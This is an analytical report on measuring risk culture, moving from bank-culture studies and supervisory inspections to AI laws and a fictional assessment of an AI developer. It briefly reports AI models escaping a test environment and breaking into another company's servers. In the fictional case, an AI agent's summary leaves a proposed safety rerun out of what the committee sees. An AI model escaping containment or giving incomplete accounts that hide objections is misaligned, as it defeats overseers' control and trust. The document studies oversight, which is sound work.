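All of these studies compare banks as they are, so some unmeasured difference could explain the results. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank for an online survey. About half answered seven questions about their job, such as which bank employed them. The others answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched.

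Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results. They knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win about $20 on each toss. To add some competition, they were paid only if their reported winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. Nobody could tell whether a particular employee had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half of its tosses.

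The employees who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had thought about their job reported winning 58.2%. This second group misreported about 16% of the tosses they lost, assuming nobody lied to their own disadvantage. The difference between the groups is about 40 extra wins in 610 tosses by 61 people, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

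Cohn and colleagues then tested several other explanations. Thinking about work had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, so it does not seem to make people dishonest in general. Questions about banks had no significant effect on 222 students, so the thought of money was probably not responsible either. The reminder did make bankers more likely to agree that financial success determines social status. The researchers concluded that the prevailing culture in banking favours dishonesty.

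The experiment is good evidence that the reminder changed what these employees reported, but weaker evidence about why. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that the reminder might have brought to mind the public's image of bankers instead of the bank's own norms. That image was poor, as members of the public guessed that bankers would report 64% wins, more than they expected of prison inmates.

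The study attracted a lot of attention, but Rahwan (2022), in *Dishonesty*, notes that a large project to replicate well-known experiments left it out because bankers were hard to recruit. Researchers had failed to replicate many other studies of priming, the use of small cues to influence behaviour.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 1,282 people in five groups, including 620 employees of a commercial bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 at one in the Middle East. Thinking about work made no significant difference to dishonesty at either bank or in the other groups, which included staff of financial regulators. The regulators had refused to let their employees profit from cheating, so these employees' winnings went to charity.

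The Asia-Pacific result is the more informative one because the study had nearly five times as many bankers as the original, and a word puzzle confirmed that the questions had made them think about banking. The gap between bankers who had answered questions about their work and those who had not was only about one percentage point. In the Middle East the same check failed, possibly because the puzzle did not suit the region. One of the words could be completed as "stock", but only 2 of the 71 participants who had answered questions about their work wrote that, while 47 wrote "clock".

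In the Asia-Pacific sample, both groups of bankers reported more wins than a fair coin would produce, so there was some cheating, but there was no sign that thinking about the bank increased it.

In the new experiment, the top prize was about $140 instead of $200, and participants, unlike those in the original, knew that the research concerned norms and attitudes among professionals. The most serious difference is who took part. Rahwan and Fasolo (2019) report in *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive* that they approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. The banks had read about the first study, and those with the most to hide were presumably the least willing to join a second.

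*Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports that the original researchers made the same point in their reply. The bank they studied did trading and investment banking and had been involved in several legal disputes over its practices. They also said they had never meant to imply that every bank has a bad culture, although their paper referred to the prevailing culture of the industry.

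On balance, the larger study makes it unreasonable to generalize the original finding to all bankers. The effect may have been real at one troubled bank or a result of chance, and only another experiment at a similar bank could settle which. Neither study tested whether culture makes a bank take dangerous risks, since lying about a coin toss for $20 is more like rigging a benchmark than misjudging interest rates.

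### Whether the results support inspections

The claim that culture measures correlate with outcomes is the best supported of the three. Researchers studying British, European and American banks with quite different measures have mostly found a correlation in the direction they expected. The true correlation is very unlikely to be zero, but it is probably weaker than the published one, because null results are harder to publish and several of the measures partly capture strategy, governance or risk itself.

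It is less certain that culture scores add much to predictions made from financial data. Suss and colleagues provide the best evidence, since they controlled for balance-sheet differences and looked two years ahead. But a model that fits past data can still forecast badly. A harder test would build one model from financial data up to 2015 and another that also included culture scores, then compare how well they predicted the following five years. Banks' losses in 1998 do improve on predictions from the balance sheet, but those losses are measured by share prices and may have little to do with culture.

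The link to supervisors' inspections is mostly an assumption, because the researchers measured things that a DNB inspector examines only in part or not at all.

| Study | What it measured | Overlap with a DNB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Suss and colleagues | Complaints, fraud, late data and similar traces | Little, except as background |
| Sheedy and Griffin | Employees' perceptions of their own unit | Close to DNB's staff survey |
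| Bianchi and colleagues | What banks profess about risk | Some, since inspectors compare words with behaviour |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Rank and pay of risk officers, and the risk committee | Some, but DNB treats this as governance |
| Fahlenbrach and colleagues | Share-price losses in 1998 | None |
| Cohn and colleagues | Honesty after a reminder of work | None |

None of them observed how a board argues, which is the distinctive part of DNB's method. Evidence that complaints and frauds predict later trouble would not show that inspectors' ratings of boards do too, even if banks with many complaints and frauds tend to have worse boards. For example, if the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with a culture score, and the score has a correlation of 0.3 with later trouble, the correlation between the ratings and later trouble could be anything from −0.68 to 0.98. Finding it requires comparing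 the ratings with outcomes directly.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made that comparison, and researchers were still calling in 2025 for validated ways to measure particular dimensions of risk culture. Supervisors could make the comparison themselves. DNB, for example, could calculate unobtrusive indicators for the banks it has inspected and check whether those rated red score worse than those rated green. It could then test whether the ratings predicted trouble better than the indicators and the banks' accounts did.

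DNB probably has too few banks to test on its own whether its ratings predict outcomes. With the 19 banks in its 2023 review, a correlation would have to be above about 0.46 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so DNB would probably miss a real but moderate relationship. Supervisors in several countries would need to rate boards in the same way and then pool their ratings.

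## What is known and required about risk culture at frontier AI developers

No public authority seems to hold ratings of risk culture at frontier AI developers. An assessor studying a developer in late 2026 would have to start from a European code, a few American state laws, the developers' own documents and insiders' public statements.

### The European code of practice

The nearest equivalent to the FSB's guidance is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can also comply another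 way.

Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", and the code gives seven examples of indicators. Three closely follow FSB indicators: tone from the top, challenge of decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The FSB's remaining indicator, accountability, roughly corresponds to a separate measure in the code on who is responsible for what.

The other four examples concern speaking up. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the safety framework. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. It tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who takes a well-founded concern to the authorities.

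The survey is the most promising example because it depends on what employees think, whereas a company can set up a reporting channel that employees are afraid to use. But the developer would run the survey itself, and the code does not say how many employees have to feel comfortable. Since the indicators are only examples, a developer could presumably rely on the others and not run a survey.

The measure on responsibilities resembles the three lines of defence at a bank. The first line is executives such as the head of research, the second is an executive who must not also run research or products, and the third is an internal auditor or someone in a similar role.

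The Commission's AI Office can check all this, mainly by asking for records. Signatories have to keep track of their key decisions on severe risks to show the Office they have followed the code, but they need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. This is a serious weakness for an assessor of culture. Minutes from the time might show that someone raised a doubt about a model and nobody answered, but people compiling a summary a year later would know how the release had turned out and might well omit the doubt.

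At least once a year, signatories must assess whether they have followed their own safety framework, including any departures from it and the reasons. This record could be more useful, because an assessor could ask who approved each departure and whether anyone had objected.

Signatories must also report serious incidents, describing the chain of events and analysing the root cause. Unlike DNB's root-cause analyses, the code's analysis concentrates on what the model produced, what contributed to it and which safeguards failed. A developer could probably complete it without mentioning that an engineer had earlier warned about a safeguard that failed.

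The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists these powers as requests for information, access to models and recalls. The code's measures on culture and record-keeping do not give the AI Office a right to interview staff or attend meetings.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. The law's text, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model, within 15 days.

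The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This gives the framework more force than a bank's value statement, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

SB 53 gives the state no right to interview employees, read minutes or attend meetings. In a lawsuit, the attorney general could presumably obtain documents and testimony, but would need to suspect a violation first. Otherwise the state has to wait for an employee to come forward.

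SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Directors would therefore find it hard to say they had never heard of a problem. These quarterly files would be excellent evidence of how a board treats bad news, but SB 53 does not require the company to show them to an outside assessor.

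The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often use them to test models for safety. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, though the employee can also sue for damages. If a danger does not involve a violation of the law, SB 53 protects only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

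An employee may use the internal channel in good faith without being able to meet that standard. If the company then identifies them and retaliates, they may have no claim under SB 53. The law therefore gives the least protection to employees with early, uncertain concerns, which a company with a good risk culture would most want to hear.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate places this work in an office inside the department. When the governor first signed the law, Government Technology reported that the office would assess large developers and issue annual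 reports.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. None of these accounts mentions interviews, minutes or board meetings. The office might gain some access through its own rules, but developers would probably fight any rule that let officials sit in on a board meeting.

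Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, including whether they follow their own frameworks. The developer and auditor must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

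The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. This should cover minutes if they bear on whether the developer followed its framework. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who cannot take notes would struggle to compare five people's accounts of the same decision.

The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. An organisation chart can show that someone was appointed, but to judge whether that person has any power, the auditor would need to know what happened when they last opposed a release. The audit clause does not mention interviews, although a developer could agree to them.

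The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is more than DNB discloses about individual banks. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who can recommend changes but not require them.

| Law or code | Access to staff | Access to records of decisions | Access to meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | No right to interview in the measures on culture and records | Key risk decisions, on request | None in those measures |
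| California SB 53 | Employees may come forward, but the state has no right to interview them | Published documents and incident reports, but not minutes | None |
| New York RAISE Act | May depend on the new office's rules | Published framework and incident reports; more may depend on the rules | May depend on the new office's rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | The audit clause does not mention interviews | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | The audit clause does not mention meetings |

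The state laws may not last in their present form. Government Technology noted that a federal executive order was intended to limit states' authority over AI by threatening to withhold broadband funding.

### What a score for risk culture measures

Outsiders who rate developers have mostly worked from published documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

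Anthropic scored highest, with 34% overall, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. The researchers chose a demanding standard, so a score of 18% does not mean a company deals with only 18% of its risks.

Three of the criteria concern culture. The table shows the scores for the five companies that the researchers consider leaders in model capabilities and for NVIDIA, a chip company that also trains models.

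| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% |

NVIDIA has the highest risk-culture score of the 12 companies. Frameworks get credit for committing the company to building a strong risk culture, or for including measures that might contribute to one, such as training and safety drills. NVIDIA's framework refers to "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk.

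The 75% therefore measures how well NVIDIA's document describes practices that could support a good risk culture. Like the culture measures based on banks' own texts, it reflects only what the company says about itself. The researchers did not ask NVIDIA's engineers when they last took part in a drill, or whether anyone had delayed a product because of what an interview revealed. A company that held monthly drills but did not mention them in its framework would get no credit for them.

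The two scores of 50% show that the evidence behind a score can have little to do with culture. xAI's framework mentions a possible survey of employees about "important future developments in AI", which would show what they expect from the technology but not whether they feel free to object to a release. Anthropic earned credit for mandatory information security training. NVIDIA scored only 10% for speaking up. A bank supervisor would hesitate to praise a risk culture without knowing whether employees could report bad news.

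Risk culture also has little effect on the overall score. Governance makes up a quarter of the total, culture a tenth of governance, and this criterion a third of culture, so the criterion is worth about 0.8% of the total. NVIDIA's 75% on this criterion accounts for only about 0.6 percentage points of its overall score of 16%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may manage risk better than its framework suggests, or may not do what it promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

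Other raters use broader evidence and get different results. A project called AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% here, although Google DeepMind scored 20% in both ratings. Nobody seems to have tested whether either rating predicts how a developer behaves. The evidence is weaker than for banks, where researchers have at least compared culture scores with later losses.

The frameworks are still useful for deciding what to ask. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews risks and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can also decide without the group. An outsider would need internal records to find out how often this happens.

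### Proposals for internal audit

Most of the frameworks contain little about independent checks inside the company. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit, and eight scored 0% on having a senior executive dedicated to risk. Only Anthropic scored well on the second, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The researchers could not tell whether this officer makes risk decisions or checks those made by others, two jobs that a bank would normally separate.

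*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests how developers could fill part of this gap. The internal auditors would report directly to the board and could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and governance. An audit of governance would cover who has the authority to release a model, how staff escalate concerns, and who can override a safety decision.

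Such an audit would be cheaper than testing models, and its results would stay valid longer because companies change their decision procedures less often than their models. The main question is how often to do it. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company would make about three major release decisions between annual audits.

The researchers also discuss who should do the auditing. A company's own auditors know it well and pose less of a security risk, but may be less independent. An outside firm has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists. Auditors might see only the information each task requires, or study sensitive material in a secure room.

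This proposal comes closer to a culture assessment than any of the laws do, because its list of things auditors might need includes staff interviews and incident records. An auditor interested mainly in how people make decisions would also need less access to code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are among a developer's most sensitive secrets. But an internal audit of governance would normally establish whether people followed the procedure. If everyone required to approve a release signed off, the auditor might find nothing wrong, even if two of them had signed because they thought objecting was pointless.

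Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies, and that frequent audits would slow down developers and safety teams. Their argument rests mostly on experience in other industries, which is mixed, since banks have had internal auditors for decades and some of those banks failed.

Outside scrutiny currently focuses on the models. Developers commission tests of dangerous capabilities from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and obtain security certificates. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of similar checks on governance as a whole, or on whether companies follow their frameworks. Two companies did commit to checks of this kind in their frameworks, G42 to annual external audits of its compliance and Anthropic to a roughly annual review limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

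No developer seems to have published a staff survey or an independent review of its safety culture in 2025 or 2026. Some may well run such surveys privately. Outsiders would learn more from even the response rate and the share of safety staff who felt able to object than from another page in a developer's framework.

### Evidence from conduct

Changes to a developer's rules are better evidence of its risk culture than the rules alone, because they have dates and may coincide with a decision that the old rules would have made harder. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider threat covered by its security standard one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that had to meet that standard. The company may have realised that the original standard was badly drafted, or it may have been unable to meet it in time. Internal records showing when and why someone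 first proposed the change would help to distinguish these explanations.

Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils involved in governing risk. A later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement about what it "may" provide to them. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, but accept that a company can simplify a document without changing what it does.

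Promises to stop work deserve particular attention because keeping them could require a large sacrifice from a developer. None of the 12 frameworks scored above 50% for them. In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached a critical level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready, while xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models in some circumstances, but in February 2026 it released a new version of its framework that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

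Anthropic published a long explanation of why it thought the change was appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a reasonable argument for flexibility, which is that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic was also more open than developers that made changes without explaining them. But a public explanation gives the argument that prevailed without showing who inside the company disagreed or whether their objections affected the final text.

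A developer's announcement that it has paused or delayed work needs similar care. Pausing sets a developer back, so it is stronger evidence of its priorities than a sentence in a framework. But the developer decides what to disclose, and a delay can also have technical or commercial causes. Outsiders rarely hear about proposals to pause that were rejected, which would be better evidence of the culture.

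Former employees can describe some of a developer's risk culture. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike was well placed to know, and Altman did not dispute the criticism. But the criticism was one person's judgement after a disagreement with management, and Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

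In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Because the 13 chose to sign, their letter cannot show how common their view was among their colleagues, which an anonymous survey of all staff could measure.

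In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The company then had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, which is probably more access than any outside assessor of culture has had at a frontier AI developer.

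In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation into the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The investigation did not cover how the board usually made decisions, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

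Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in a podcast that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that the review had concluded that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal. Both could be right, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells them about safety without believing that any product is unsafe. An inspector could compare the board's papers with what the safety staff wrote at the time, but the public has only the summary of the review and the directors' conflicting accounts.

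## Carrying out a culture assessment at a frontier AI developer

No frontier AI developer seems to have undergone a DNB-style assessment, so the following example uses a fictional developer, Northmere. Its staff and all figures about it are also fictional.

Northmere has 1,200 employees. Its founder is chief executive, holds 55% of the votes and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. A trust meant to protect the company's safety mission appoints the other three.

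Under its safety framework, Northmere must add stronger safeguards before it releases any model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated network break-ins. Its newest model completed 13 of 50, or 26%. The head of research objected that in five of the 13 the model had used a password that an engineer had left in the test environment by mistake. Without those five, the score was 8 of 45, or 18%. The safety testers replied that real attackers look for forgotten passwords too. One of them proposed removing the passwords and rerunning the five simulations, which would take four days. If the model had succeeded in three or more of them, its score would have been at least 22%, and Northmere would have needed the safeguards. Nobody reran them, and the company released the model eight days after the original result.

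The assessors study how Northmere made this decision. Like DNB's inspectors, they do not try to make it again themselves.

### How an AI developer differs from a bank

Much of DNB's method carries over because the situation is similar to those it assesses at banks. A small group of leaders under commercial pressure had to act on technical advice, and some of the specialists disagreed. The assessors can still ask who objected and what happened next. The table shows the main differences.

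| | Large bank | Frontier AI developer | What the assessors change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers first from a bad decision | Usually the bank, whose capital absorbs losses | Possibly people outside the company | They can't wait for trouble to appear in the accounts |
| Limits on risk | Capital rules and the board's risk appetite | Largely the developer's own safety framework | They ask who interprets the framework and who can change it |
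| Where people decide | Boards and committees that keep minutes | Probably more often in chat | They read messages as well as minutes |
| Pace | A large acquisition can take months | About three major releases a year | They report between releases |
| Who does the work | Mostly employees | Employees and AI agents | They examine the agents' instructions and who checks the results |
| Institutions to compare | More than 100 large banks in the euro area | Perhaps six | They have little idea of what is normal |

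The most important difference between a bank and an AI developer is who a poor culture harms first. DNB expects a board's bad habits to show up eventually in the bank's accounts, but an AI developer's revenue could keep growing until one of its models causes a disaster. Early signs in people's behaviour are therefore more valuable at an AI developer, but also much harder to check against results.

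Assessors should look for a habit that Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, described to Starling Insights. He said that people who move into finance from technology solve problems quickly, but often by trial and error, which he thinks is the wrong approach to many of the issues regulated institutions face. At an AI developer, trial and error may suit most product decisions, because the company can withdraw a bad feature. It is less suited to decisions about a dangerous model, particularly if the company publishes the model's weights, which it can't take back.

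### Who could carry out the assessment

A regulator, a hired auditor and a team of invited reviewers would get different answers to the same questions.

| | Regulator | Hired auditor | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the law allows, even if the developer objects | What the law and the contract allow | What the developer agrees to |
| Independence | The developer does not choose the regulator, though long contact can make officials too friendly | The developer chooses and pays the auditor | The developer chooses the reviewers and need not invite them back |
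| Power to act | Orders and fines, if a law covers the problem | Recommendations and a critical report | Publication, if the agreement permits it |

In principle, a regulator with a bank supervisor's powers would be the best choice to carry out the assessment, but no authority clearly has such powers over AI developers. Even officials who have such powers may not use them. Maijoor thinks bank supervisors find stronger measures difficult because they are close to the banks and might lose in court. In Illinois, a hired auditor could do the work from 2028, but the audit would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own framework.

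Existing voluntary reviews concentrate on technology. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor its AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

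In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November OpenAI announced the programme, with four outside organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

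Assessors have less access than Altman's promise suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes a voluntary programme with credible partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

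Northmere's assessors work under a voluntary agreement because a developer could arrange one today. They need more access to people, and much less to technology, than the evaluators at OpenAI have. Some of the terms come from AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The assessors keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on what they find. Northmere also gives up any right to withdraw before publication, because a company could use that right to suppress important findings. Charnock and colleagues mention such an exit clause as a way to encourage developers to take part.

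Even with good terms, a developer that volunteers is probably not typical. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be more willing to commission a review when they expect it to be favourable.

### A team that can follow the dispute

DNB's inspectors pay little attention to the content of a discussion. This approach would not work at Northmere, because a psychologist who hears that five simulations were contaminated can't tell whether the claim is a good argument or an excuse. The team therefore has two organisational psychologists, two engineers who have run security tests on AI models, and a former bank examiner used to tracing decisions through committees.

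Before any interviews, the engineers read the arguments about the five simulations with names and job titles removed. They conclude that both sides had a reasonable point and that the rerun would have been easy and would probably have settled the matter. So the head of research was not wrong to question the test, and the company's mistake, if it made one, was skipping the rerun.

Engineers with these skills are scarce, and many have worked for a developer or would like to. An engineer who hopes to join Northmere next year has a reason to assess it leniently. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators. They consider a ban on anyone with past ties impractical because there are so few qualified people, and put more weight on disclosing conflicts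 of interest.

The AI Evaluator Forum also wants developers to let in several organisations and allow them to publish their disagreements. At Northmere, one engineer and one psychologist come from a second organisation and may write a dissenting opinion. This arrangement partly replaces DNB's practice of having outsiders challenge the findings.

### The release file and the messages

The assessors begin by putting the events in order.

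| Day | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The testers report 13 of 50 | Test log |
| 2 | The head of research disputes five of the successes | Chat |
| 3 | A tester proposes the rerun; the founder tells four senior colleagues that the result "looks fine" | Chat |
| 5 | Product staff give customers a launch date | Email |
| 7 | The risk memo reports 8 of 45 and puts the original score in an appendix | Release file |
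| 8 | The release committee approves the launch in 30 minutes | Minutes |
| 9 | Northmere releases the model | Public announcement |

The messages and emails show that customers had a launch date three days before the committee met. Someone who read only the minutes would miss this and think that the committee had considered a score of 18%, found it below the limit and approved the release.

The assessors read about 300 messages on the test and find 14 objections, six to delaying the release and eight to going ahead. Five of the six objections to a delay got a reply that dealt with the point, compared with two of the eight objections to the release. Colleagues may have replied in person, so the assessors ask the six people whose objections to the release went unanswered. Four never got an answer, one got one by phone, and one can't remember.

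These messages are unusually good evidence because people wrote them before they knew an assessor would read them. Messages will be weaker evidence in the next assessment, because staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't observe, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Later assessments will therefore have to rely more on interviews, and assessors should ask about any sudden drop in written objections.

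Trade secrets are less of an obstacle in a culture assessment than in a technical review, because the assessors need to know that the model completed 13 of 50 simulations but not how Northmere trained it. An outside lawyer first removes personal messages from the files. The assessors then read them on company laptops in a locked room, much as the ECB's on-site inspectors work in secured offices with read-only access to a bank's systems.

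Northmere's own lawyers may check the assessors' notes on documents for trade secrets but may not see the interview notes. But the assessors can't promise complete secrecy. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The assessors therefore use code numbers instead of names in their interview notes and keep the list of names for as short a time as possible.

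### Work done by AI agents

An AI agent ran Northmere's simulations, and another summarised the chat for the release committee. The summary left out the proposed rerun, and two committee members say they read nothing else about the dispute.

If an employee had written the summary, the assessors would ask why it left out the proposal. An agent's account of its own reasons is poor evidence, but the assessors can repeat its task exactly, which they couldn't do with a person. They give the same model the same messages and instructions 20 times, and it omits the proposal 14 times. The instructions include a line telling the model to leave out points that leaders have already settled. When the assessors delete this line, the model omits the proposal only three times.

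The agent had apparently treated the founder's "looks fine" as a decision. The cultural questions are then which person wrote the instruction and why nobody compared the summary with the original discussion. Once agents do more of the research, the number of records could become a serious problem. METR and Redwood Research had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse after the Hugging Face incident. The AI tools they used were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

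### Interviews and the fear of leaks

The assessors interview 25 people: eight leaders (including the founder and three other directors), nine safety staff and eight people from product and research. The questions are much like DNB's, but the interviewees have more reason to be afraid than DNB's do.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The three feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees at any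 developer might conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking to an assessor.

Bank staff can tell colleagues that the supervisor requires them to answer, but Northmere's staff cannot, because its review is voluntary. Northmere therefore confirms in writing to all staff that talking to the assessors is authorised work. The assessors choose the interviewees from the full staff list. They also hold 15 short conversations on routine matters, so that managers learn little from seeing who enters the interview room.

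OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research would be unsuitable for this purpose. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would then learn who had come forward.

| | Leaders (8) | Safety (9) | Product and research (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the release was settled before the committee met | 2 | 8 | 7 |
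| Had a doubt that they did not raise with anyone who could stop it | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Said a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Safety staff lost the argument, so they have a reason to describe the process as unfair. The finding is considerably more convincing because seven of the eight product and research staff also thought the release was settled early, even though they mostly got the release they wanted.

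The answers about competitors reveal a different problem, which is that employees don't seem to question the belief that Northmere has to stay ahead of less careful companies. The company looks very open, because employees write long criticisms of each other's work and of the founder's. But when the assessors sort 60 of these from the past six months, they find that 57 are about how to build or test models, three are about whether to release a particular model, and none is about that belief.

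The belief may be true, but it makes every delay look dangerous, so leaders can overrule a safety objection in the name of safety. A timid bank board is easy to notice because its meetings are quiet, but an assessor could listen to fierce arguments at Northmere for weeks without noticing that nobody disputes this belief. The assessors therefore ask each interviewee what test result would justify delaying a release by a month, and only four of the 25 can name one. Assessors from AI safety organisations may share the belief, which is another reason to include a bank examiner.

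### The survey, split by team

All 1,200 employees receive an anonymous survey, and 840 reply.

| Team | Employees | Replies | "We debate safety openly" | "Safety objections to a release get a real answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and sales | 500 | 350 | 91% | 82% |
| Research and engineering | 580 | 400 | 90% | 74% |
| Safety | 120 | 90 | 84% | 30% |
| All | 1,200 | 840 | 90% | 73% |

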